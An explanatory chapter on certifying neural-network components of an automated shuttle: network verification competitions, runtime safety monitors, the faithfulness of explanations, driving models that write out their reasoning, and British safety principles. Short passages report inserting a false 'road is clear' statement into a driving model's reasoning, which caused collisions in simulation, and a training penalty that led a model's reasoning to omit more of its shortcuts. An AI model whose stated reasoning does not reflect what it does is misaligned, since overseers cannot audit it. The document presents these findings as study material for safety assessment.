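An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on shared problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and disproving 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The set includes a property on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017.

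The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It also won the previous year, when the main track had 16 sets of problems instead of 24, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table gives some of its 2026 results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
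|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Holds for every state within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right over stated ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly, for example by 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
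| General image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label stays the same under small changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools can handle large networks, but for images they prove very modest properties. A proof can cover the whole working range of a controller with a handful of inputs, but for an image network it covers only a single picture and its near copies. The road-sign results also show that test accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of property. The best of those networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests, yet the tool found damaging changes in most of the cases it tried and proved none of them safe.

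A maker can train a network to be easier to verify, but the network will be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks. Two were trained on a standard set of small photographs to resist the smallest changes, and the more accurate of these labelled 85 per cent of the photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. A certifier who insists on provable networks may therefore get a shuttle that detects fewer pedestrians. Verification also still took a lot of computing. Of 60,000 checks on the six networks, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer, using about five weeks of computing in total.

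The tools make mistakes. In the 2026 main track, one gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, another gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The second-placed tool, which an AI coding assistant largely built over two months, gave none. Mistaken proofs are especially hard to catch. On one set of 200 problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, so the results can't show whether ACT's 77 extra proofs are right.

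An assessor should therefore ask for results from two independently written tools. She can also run the tools on problems with known answers, and the competition provides two sets of these. Proofs that other software can check would be better still, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the competition.

For a learned component, the certifier needs the network's exact weights and structure, the properties in machine-readable form, the tool's version and settings, and every outcome, including timeouts. The verified weights must be the ones in the vehicle. Even then, the vehicle's computer may round numbers differently from the tool. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding prevented their program from guaranteeing soundness. The competition's new file format can describe several networks in one property, so an assessor could use it to check whether a retrained network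 still gives the same answers as its predecessor over a stated range.

### Why "detects every pedestrian" is not a property

Every property in the table consists of a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write the range in metres, degrees and metres per second. Nobody can write such a range for "a pedestrian is in view". Even a 52-by-52-pixel colour picture contains 8,112 numbers, and the property would have to define which combinations of them show a pedestrian. An engineer with that definition would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need the network.

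Researchers use a substitute called local robustness. They take one picture *x* with a known label and prove that the network gives the same label to every picture *x′* in which no pixel value differs by more than a small amount *δ*:

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *δ* for every pixel value *i*

The competition includes a version for a cut-down object detector. At least one of the detector's boxes must still find the same object after any small change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

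Robustness proofs for 10,000 photographs cover only a tiny neighbourhood around each one. If a person in one of the photographs takes a step, the pixels along her outline change from coat to road, and the new picture lies outside the neighbourhood. A photograph of a woman pushing a bicycle is far from all of these neighbourhoods unless the set includes such a photograph. A network can also be robust but wrong, by giving the same incorrect label to a picture and all its neighbours.

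A proof can cover more situations if a second network generates the images. In another set of competition problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The tool then checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the true one for every image in a small range of settings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases and disproved 12. These proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. If it never produces a vehicle in fog, for example, they don't cover fog, so the certifier has to examine the generator as part of the specification.

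### A simple guard around an opaque controller

If nobody can verify the main controller, the maker can try to make its mistakes harmless. In a common design, sometimes called a Simplex architecture, the opaque controller drives while a small runtime monitor checks the distance ahead. Switching logic transfers control to a simple backup, which only brakes, while there is still room to stop. The certifier can then concentrate on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup, which may be short enough to model-check.

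The switching condition has to allow for the worst thing the controller could do before the next check. Suppose the shuttle travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *D*. The controller may accelerate at up to *a*, the backup brakes at *b*, and *τ* is the time between checks plus the delay before the brakes act. The controller may stay in charge only while

*D* > *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*b*

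The first two terms are the distance the shuttle covers before the brakes act, if the controller accelerates throughout that time. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed the shuttle has then reached. As long as the condition holds, the backup can still stop the shuttle if it takes over at the next check.

At 10 m/s, with *a* = 1 m/s², a check every 0.1 s, a brake delay of 0.3 s and dry-road braking of 5 m/s², the right-hand side is 4 + 0.08 + 10.8, or about 14.9 m. On a wet road, where the shuttle brakes at only 3 m/s², it rises to 22.1 m. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, it can switch too late, and the shuttle may hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h even though the monitor's code is correct.

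The proof therefore rests on assumptions, and the certifier has to see the evidence for each of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the certifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The measured distance is right | Fog or a dirty lens; a monitor that gets its distance from the network it guards | A separate sensor, its error limits and its results in bad weather |
| The brakes achieve *b* | Rain, ice or worn brakes | The worst surface in the operational design domain, and how the monitor allows for it |
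| The brakes act within *τ* | A busy computer runs the check late | A timing analysis and the longest measured delay |
| Nothing appears within the stopping distance | A child runs out from between parked vans | Speed limits near places where people may be hidden |
| The guard still works when the controller fails | Both use the same computer or power supply | Wiring, source code and fault tests |
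| Stopping is safe | The shuttle stops on a railway crossing, or with a bus close behind | A list of places where the backup must do something else |

The Uber car in Tempe had a possible guard of this sort, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it. Volvo's simulations of that system were encouraging but assumed ideal sensors, the first assumption in the table.

The certifier can't ignore the opaque controller altogether. It needs a log of how often the backup takes over, because a shuttle that brakes hard every few minutes will injure standing passengers. The guard also covers only the property it monitors, so this one would not stop the shuttle from running a red light at an empty junction.

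### How often monitors miss errors

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a distance check works better for some machines than for others. A factory robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to each obstacle its laser detects, and stop for any of them. A road vehicle that did the same would keep stopping for traffic that only required it to slow down. The vehicle needs a learned component to tell a pedestrian from a moving car, and that component then needs monitoring.

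The network's confidence score is a poor guide to whether it is right, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. Many researchers have instead built detectors for unfamiliar inputs, such as a dog on the road when the network has no class for dogs. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, whether an input is familiar does not reliably show whether it is safe. They report that the best image classifier on one standard test got about 9 per cent of the pictures wrong, even though the pictures were of a familiar kind. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches.

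A monitor's high score for spotting unfamiliar pictures therefore doesn't give a certifier its miss rate, which the maker has to measure with its own network. Suppose the shuttle's network misses a pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 test pictures, and the monitor flags 90 of those errors. The monitor's miss rate is 10 per cent. If it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct results, it raises 198 false alarms, more than two for every error it catches. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through.

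One overall rate isn't enough either, because a monitor that works well in fog may do badly with winter clothing or an overturned lorry. Ferreira and colleagues want makers to test the monitor against each threat that the safety analysis identifies. Each test needs many examples of the network's errors. Even a monitor that catches all 100 errors in a test could, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. A maker may struggle to collect 100 cases of its network missing someone with a bicycle.

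The maker can multiply the network's miss rate by the monitor's only if the monitor does as well on the shuttle's route as it did in the test. In that case, a network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor that misses one error in 100 would together miss one pedestrian in 100,000. But if the two share a camera or learned from the same pictures, a dark, rainy evening can make both fail at once. The certifier should ask to see the pictures on which both failed, as well as the two rates.

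## Using explanations of a learned model as evidence

Suppose the shuttle's network detects 97 per cent of the pedestrians in its test pictures. Whether that figure holds on the hospital road depends on what the network reacts to in the pictures, and neither the score nor a robustness proof around each picture shows that. An explanation of a learned model is an account of what led to its output. Software can produce a convincing-looking explanation for almost any network, often within seconds. Explanations can help a certifier find faults, because the certifier can then test each suspected fault, but they are much weaker evidence that no faults exist.

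*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes two well-known faults of this kind in medical models. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on marks specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease. Another model learned that asthma patients had a lower risk of complications, because it did not account for the aggressive care they usually receive. Tests on data from the same hospitals would probably have missed both faults, since the data would have contained the same marks and pattern of care.

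### How the main kinds of explanation work

An influence map colours each part of a picture according to how much it affected the output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If the network gives the picture *x* a pedestrian score *s*(*x*), the influence of pixel value *i* is

*φᵢ* = ∂*s* / ∂*xᵢ*

which is the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel value. A computer can work out all these values in a single pass back through the network. But a gradient describes only very small changes. If the score is already close to its maximum, no single pixel alters it much, and the map may be almost blank around a pedestrian on whom the score entirely depends. Several refinements try to correct this, for example by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures that fade in from black.

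A test with altered inputs avoids the problem by making a large change. The engineer erases the pedestrian's bag or the road markings, runs the network again and compares the scores. This requires no access to the weights. The main risk is that the edited picture doesn't look like one a camera would produce, and the network reacts to the smudge where the bag used to be.

Engineers can also inspect the network's internal features by recording the outputs of its hidden units. They might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those outputs whether the picture contains a zebra crossing. If the probe succeeds, the outputs contain information about crossings, but the network may not use that information. To find out, engineers suppress the relevant pattern and check whether the pedestrian score changes.

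Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a sentence of reasoning, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path for the vehicle.

| Kind of explanation | What the assessor needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Influence map | The weights, or a maker willing to run the tool on the assessor's pictures | Taking a sensible-looking map for a true one |
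| Altered inputs | The means to run the network on new pictures | Blaming the missing object for an effect of the editing |
| Internal features | The weights and the outputs of hidden units | Assuming that the network uses everything it represents |
| Written reasoning | The text, the path, and a way to insert different text | Assuming that the text caused the path |

### A detector that relies on the crossing

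Suppose 96 per cent of the people in the shuttle's test pictures are standing on a zebra crossing. The assessor asks for influence maps of 400 such pictures. On average, 35 per cent of the influence falls on the person and 45 per cent on the surrounding stripes.

The maps raise a suspicion but don't confirm it. Some influence from the ground could be legitimate, because a person's feet and shadow help to show where she is. The assessor therefore uses an editing program to replace the stripes with plain tarmac, leaving the people untouched, and also makes versions without the people. The invented results below show how often the network reports a pedestrian.

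| | Person present | Person erased |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes present | 392 of 400 (98%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Stripes erased | 284 of 400 (71%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |

The network does respond to people, but it detects 108 fewer of them after the assessor erases the stripes. To check whether the editing itself causes this drop, the assessor instead erases an equally large patch of pavement elsewhere in each picture. The network still detects 388 people, so the editing accounts for very little of the drop.

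A track test can also confirm the fault without edited pictures. Volunteers walk across a painted crossing and then across plain tarmac, in the same clothes and light. If the network misses many more of them on the tarmac, the maker can't attribute the misses to the editing program.

The overall test score did not reveal this. Because 96 per cent of the people in the test were on crossings, a network that detects 98 per cent of them and 71 per cent of everyone else scores about 97 per cent. Outside the hospital, where patients do not keep to the crossing, it would miss more than a quarter of the people away from it. The maker can retrain the network with more pictures of such people, but the assessor should then repeat the whole assessment, because the new network may rely on another shortcut, such as the kerb.

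### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the real cause of the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. Plausibility is easier to achieve. The best-known demonstration is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the influence maps. The network could no longer recognise anything, so faithful maps should have changed drastically. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gave crisp outlines of objects, barely changed while the upper layers were randomised. They looked much like the output of a simple edge filter, which involves no training.

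An assessor can still use weight randomisation as a quick test for rejecting a tool. A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but may misrepresent how the network uses them.

A deletion test is more demanding. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to text models by masking words in order of their supposed influence. If the explanation is faithful, masking the most influential words first changes the output sooner than masking the least influential first. The same procedure works on regions of a picture.

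For a numerical result, the assessor can calculate the map's infidelity. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it, this is the average squared difference between the change that the map predicts and the change that occurs:

E[ ( *φ*·*I* − [ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ] )² ]

Here *I* is an alteration to the picture, *φ*·*I* is the predicted fall in the score, and E is the average over all the alterations tried. Suppose the maker of the crossing-dependent detector submits a more reassuring map, in which the person contributes 0.70 to the score and the stripes only 0.10. Erasing the person actually lowers the score by 0.80, so the squared error is 0.01. Erasing the stripes lowers it by 0.50, so the squared error is 0.16. The infidelity is the average of the two, 0.085, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too much for a map meant to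 show that the stripes hardly matter.

The result depends heavily on the choice of alterations. If the maker had only erased people, it could have reported an infidelity of 0.01. Different criteria for faithfulness can also rank the same explanations differently, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses. The certifier should therefore set the criterion and the alterations before the maker calculates any results.

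Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show that the model is good. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image models to ignore shortcuts. Some made the models more robust when the shortcut changed but their explanations less faithful. The paper also points out that a more faithful explanation only captures the model's current decision process better, and that process may still use the wrong evidence. For example, a faithful map of the shuttle's detector would highlight the stripes.

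### Stability, coverage and repeatability

If a little fog in an image changes the explanation of a model's decision but not the decision itself, the assessor can't tell which explanation to believe. A common measure of stability is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes by no more than a small, fixed amount. This measure isn't enough on its own, because a tool that gave the same explanation for every image would be perfectly stable.

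In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the stability of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that writes one sentence of reasoning with each path. They applied eight disturbances to the camera pictures from 1,996 recorded driving scenes: four strengths of noise, two of fog, one that made the pictures too dark and one that made them too bright. The sentence changed in 16.9 per cent of cases in light fog and in 52.7 per cent under the heaviest noise. When the sentence changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far from the original as when the sentence stayed the same.

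Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work for NVIDIA, which developed the model, conclude that a changed explanation can serve as a warning that the path is unreliable. That seems right, but they counted even one different word as a change, and in dark pictures 39 per cent of the explanations changed while the average path error rose by only 0.05 m. A bad picture can also disturb the explanation and the path separately, so the link between them doesn't show that the explanation controls the path.

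Coverage concerns which cases the maker explains. A maker that submits twelve attractive maps may have chosen them from a thousand. Even a random sample of twelve is too small, because more often than not it would miss a reliance on the background that affects 5 per cent of cases. The assessor should choose the cases and include separate samples for night, rain and people with bicycles. The sample also needs pedestrians whom the network missed. Many tools explain only the detections a network has made, so for a missed pedestrian the assessor has to ask what lowered the score at the place where the person stood.

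The assessor must also be able to reproduce the explanation. This requires the model's exact weights, the explanation tool's version and settings, and any random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Models that write out their reasoning usually choose words partly at random, so the same scene can produce different sentences on different runs. The EU vehicle rules don't mention weights. If the maker won't release them, the assessor can bring her own pictures to the maker's offices and watch the tool run on them.

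### Reasoning in words before acting

Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that when a model states its reasoning, engineers can question and audit it in ways that a black-box planner doesn't allow. This is true only if the stated reasoning is connected to the path the model plans. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. One practical reason is that writing out long reasoning is too slow for driving in real time. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning from driving models hardly affected their planning scores, while removing data about the vehicle and its route lowered them sharply.

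That experiment compared models trained on different information. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) instead tested models that were already trained. They let each model write its reasoning, altered the text, and had the model plan a path from the altered text and the same camera images. In one alteration, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In another, they deleted the text. Because harmless rewording can also shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the remaining shift with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

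| Model | Shift after rewriting the decision, as a share of the shift with blank cameras | Shift after deleting the text | Path ends on the side the text states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | None beyond a paraphrase | 7% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes from the others.)

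AutoVLA is the model most likely to mislead an assessor. Its path depends more on whether there is any text than on the decision the text contains, but the text and path usually agree, so a file of examples would look good. Of the models, Alpamayo 1.5 responds most to the meaning of its text, but less than half of its paths ended on the side stated in the text.

The last column may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are, because Manalu and colleagues took the direction from the end point of the path. A vehicle that moves left around a lorry on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) instead judged paths by hand against the stated manoeuvre. They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated versions of real drives. The reasoning was unreliable in 50 pairs, mostly because it relied on something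 that wasn't there or that the pictures didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not match the reasoning.

### Agreement without cause

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber's autonomous vehicle laboratory, show that a model's explanations can match its driving without causing it. In a simulator, ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down usually matched its driving, more closely than in the Alpamayo models. The researchers then took a piece of ORION's own reasoning that made it slow down and inserted it at every step on an empty road. The planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.437 m on average. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense reduced it by 0.429 m, and inserting only the word "depicts", repeated, reduced it by 0.846 m. ORION's text and driving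 apparently agree because both respond to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to what the inserted text meant. When the road was empty, text about a car ahead held the model back by about 20 m within six seconds. The simulator's images differ from the real ones the model was trained on, which probably exaggerated the effect, but Manalu and colleagues also found it the most sensitive to meaning of their four models.

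That sensitivity makes the text better evidence, but it also makes errors in the text more dangerous. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a statement that the road was clear when an obstacle was present. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had always stopped without the inserted text. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. If a maker offers written reasoning as evidence, the certifier should therefore ask how far the path changes when the text does and what prevents a false sentence from causing a crash.

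Comparing the text with the path can at least help to catch errors while the vehicle is driving. Among the 100 cases with reliable reasoning in *Drive the Thoughts*, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match the reasoning were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. The automatic monitors in the study were less accurate than the human judges, and finding unsafe paths that match the reasoning still requires another method.

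Several groups are trying to make the explanatory text more faithful. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on reasoning taken from a rule-based planner's internal record, so each training example contains the planner's real reasons. The trained network could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so its maker would have to repeat the text-swapping tests.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reward a model when the scene, each step of the reasoning and the path fit together. On German roads, 61.4 per cent of its outputs were fully consistent. A model trained only for an accurate path had about 4 per cent lower path error, but only 43.4 per cent of its outputs were fully consistent. They warn that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because the model may compute the path without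 using the text. On 66 scenes with artificial hazards such as a falling cyclist, their model gave a suitable reason and a matching path in only 7.6 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6 per cent.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a language model's reasoning, and the share of the model's shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The certifier should ask whether the maker rewarded or penalised the reasoning during training, and on what grounds.

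### Assessors who trust the tool too much

A faithful explanation can still mislead if its reader doesn't understand it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, studied data scientists using two popular tools. The first builds a model as a sum of curves, one for each input. The second, SHAP, divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. The study observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. It found that they trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

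The study did not involve safety assessors or driving, but there is little reason to expect assessors to do better, since the EU rules don't require them to know any machine learning. An authority could test its assessors by training a few detectors with deliberate faults, such as a reliance on stripes, and mixing them with sound ones. If the assessors can't use the explanations to identify the faulty detectors, the authority shouldn't give those explanations any weight in an approval.

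### Whether approval should depend on explanations

The simpler of the two main arguments for explanations is that they expose faults nobody thought to test for, as in the X-ray case. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reports a broad consensus that transparency and explainability are crucial for safe and reliable medical systems, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for building them into the British health service's safety work.

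The other argument is that an explanation can help show whether test results will carry over to the real world. Suppose the shuttle's detector passed a test on 10,000 pictures from other towns, but the hospital road has different paving and buildings. The result should carry over if the detector responds to the shape and movement of people, but it may be worthless there if the detector responds to the paving. Without some account of what the detector uses, the maker can only hope that the new road is similar enough to those in the pictures.

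Sceptics answer that a certifier should judge a system by its demonstrated behaviour. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing exactly how. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) accepts that explanations can help to check whether a model meets other requirements, but stresses that a model can meet them without being explainable and that the practical benefits of explainability remain unproven. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a study of a tool for detecting sepsis, questions whether clinicians have the technical expertise to interrogate a model through its explanations. The medical survey that reports a consensus in favour also warns that after-the-fact explanations, such as influence maps, are approximate and can mislead.

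The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug trial can enrol people like the future patients and count the outcomes that matter. Approval tests of a shuttle are far too short for that, so the certifier has to generalise from limited tests, with or without explanations. But a behavioural test settled the crossing case, when the assessor erased the stripes and counted the missed pedestrians. The map helped the assessor choose what to erase from the countless things in the background.

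The weight an explanation deserves therefore depends on the task.

| Certification task | What should carry the decision | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for unknown faults | Explanations and hazard analysis together | Even a rough map is useful, because a false lead costs only a test |
| Confirming a suspected fault | Altered inputs, then a physical test | To choose what to alter |
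| Showing that the detection rate meets a limit | Measured results on cases the maker didn't choose | None; a good map can't make up for a poor result |
| Extending results to untested conditions | Tests across varied backgrounds, plus a faithful explanation | To justify treating the new conditions as similar |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Rerunning the recorded case with one thing changed at a time | To narrow down the possible causes |
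| Approving a retrained network | A repeat of the tests | To reveal a new shortcut behind an unchanged score |

Extending results to untested conditions is the hardest of these tasks, because neither kind of evidence is sufficient there. If the maker can't produce an explanation that passes the tests for faithfulness, the certifier should treat claims about those conditions as unsupported. The certifier could, for example, approve the shuttle for daylight service first and exclude night service from its operational design domain until the maker has tested the detector on the hospital road after dark.

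## Validating fitness for purpose before and after approval

When a certifier approves the shuttle for daylight only, because nobody can explain how its detector works after dark, that decision narrows the shuttle's operational design domain. Validation starts from that domain. The maker states where the shuttle will run, chooses a benchmark for how safe it has to be there, derives scenarios and tests the shuttle in them. After approval, the maker checks whether its assumptions still hold. The result of each step means little unless the maker also discloses the choices behind it.

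### Setting the boundary

An operational design domain is useful only if someone can tell when the shuttle has left it. A limit of "light rain" is hard to check, but an assessor can compare "up to 4 mm of rain an hour" with local weather records. If the hospital road gets heavier rain for 60 hours a year, the maker has to explain how the shuttle detects it and what happens to passengers already on board.

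What the network has learned is also limited, and those limits rarely match the written domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. Nobody promised that it would read Chinese signs, which are outside its domain, but it may also fail to read a rare European sign inside the domain because too few training pictures showed it. The detector can also miss a sign because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and the network never learned that sign with those settings.

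The written domain reveals only the gap involving the Chinese sign. To find the other gaps, the assessor needs the number of training and test pictures for each condition in the domain, and separate test results for each condition. If the domain includes dusk and the maker has 200,000 daytime pictures but only 900 from dusk, the maker should collect more dusk pictures or remove dusk from the domain.

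### Choosing a benchmark

Both the EU and the UN rules aim for freedom from unreasonable risk. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful human driver is stricter than the EU benchmark of a manually driven vehicle, because ordinary driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers cover 3 per cent of the miles and cause a third of the deaths, everyone else has a death rate about 31 per cent below the average. A shuttle 10 per cent safer than the average would then still be clearly worse than a careful driver.

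Britain is trying to define careful driving in a way that an authority can test. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft statement and explains the reasoning behind it. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three possible standards: matching a competent and careful human driver, matching a human driver who doesn't cause a crash through their own fault, or being better overall than the average driver. When a previous government proposed the first, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some people thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. Industry replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could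 be measured.

The draft keeps the careful and competent driver as the minimum and describes the standard in ten principles. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather, behave predictably, improve road safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users and with emergency services, keep within its design limits, and suit the territory where it operates.

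Some of these principles require particular evidence. The principle on improving safety for everyone rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, so a maker would need separate results for groups such as cyclists or wheelchair users. Under the principle on territory, any human driving data used for comparison must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. An average for all drivers in another country would not meet this requirement.

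The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because it expects early fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and because crash counts arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It also left out explainability, which it thinks other parts of the regime can handle better. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. That seems fair, because an assessor can't measure whether a shuttle will "behave in a predictable manner" until someone states, for instance, how long it must signal before pulling out.

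Authorities are working on such tests. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch approval authority is considering a benchmark driver good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for the guidance on the UN rules, recognises both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches.

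To use a reference driver, the maker models a human driver, works out which collisions that driver could have avoided, and requires the shuttle to avoid them too. The certifier must see the model's parameters. At 45 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react travels 9 m further before braking than one who takes 0.75 s, so a mediocre shuttle can look good when compared with a slow reference driver. For a behavioural test, the certifier needs the marking scheme, the marks, and the name of whoever gave them.

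None of the British principles is in force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects ministers to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation. In *Driverless Vehicles*, a written parliamentary answer from December 2025, the transport minister Lightwood (2025) said the Act was on track to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

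### Deriving the scenarios

The shuttle's engineers can start by listing what varies on the route, for example four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five speeds, six kinds of road user, four directions of movement and three degrees of concealment. These alone give 4,320 combinations. Engineers often test just enough scenarios to cover every pair of values, which may take only a few dozen, but this can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. A network may cope with bicycles at night, bicycles in the rain and rain at night, yet fail to detect a bicycle on a rainy night.

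Such a list contains only what the engineers thought of, so they should add scenarios from crash records, the hazard analysis, test drivers' reports and a few days of watching the hospital entrance. Recorded driving is also biased because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, some situations are too expensive or dangerous to record. For example, if the test drivers stayed at the depot on icy mornings, the recordings will include no driving on icy roads.

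The assessor needs to see the scenarios that the maker left out as well as those it used. Suppose the maker reports that the shuttle passed 980 of 1,000 scenarios, but it had started with 1,200 and removed 200 as unrealistic, including 150 that the shuttle had failed. On the full list, the pass rate is 86 per cent instead of 98. Some of the removals may be reasonable, but the assessor can judge that only if the maker kept the removed scenarios and recorded why it removed each one.

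She also needs to know how often each scenario occurs in real life. If all 20 reported failures involve people stepping out from between parked vans, and this happens every day at the hospital gate, a 98 per cent pass rate should not reassure her. She should also ask which scenarios the engineers used during development, since passing those shows only that they fixed the problems they knew about.

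### Whether to believe the simulator

Most of these scenarios will run in simulation, because staging thousands of them on a track would take years. The results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate. The maker can provide evidence of its accuracy by running the same scenario in simulation and on a track and comparing the outcomes. The invented figures below show how far away the shuttle first detects a dummy pedestrian.

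| Conditions | On the track | In simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 62 m | 64 m | 3% |
| Dusk, dry | 48 m | 50 m | 4% |
| Night, dry | 35 m | 37 m | 6% |
| Night, rain | 22 m | 33 m | 50% |

The simulator is accurate in dry conditions but badly wrong on a rainy night, perhaps because it omits the glare of headlights on a wet road. The shuttle needs almost 30 m to stop at its reduced wet-weather speed of 45 km/h, and the error is large enough that the shuttle avoids the pedestrian in simulation but hits her on the track. Reporting only the average error of 16 per cent would have hidden this. The maker should state that the simulator is not valid for rain at night, and test those scenarios physically.

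The assessor should choose some of the comparison runs herself. Engineers usually adjust a simulator until it agrees with a set of measurements, so its agreement with those measurements proves little. She also needs every comparison that failed, the spread between repeated track runs, and the version of the simulator, because a graphics update can change the shuttle's simulated camera images.

Until recently, there was no internationally agreed way to make this judgement. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that the standards body ISO had published ISO/PAS 34506:2026 for this purpose. The standard qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, its development process and its use. For the shuttle, the third level could mean checking that nobody used the simulator for rain at night after the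 comparison had ruled that out.

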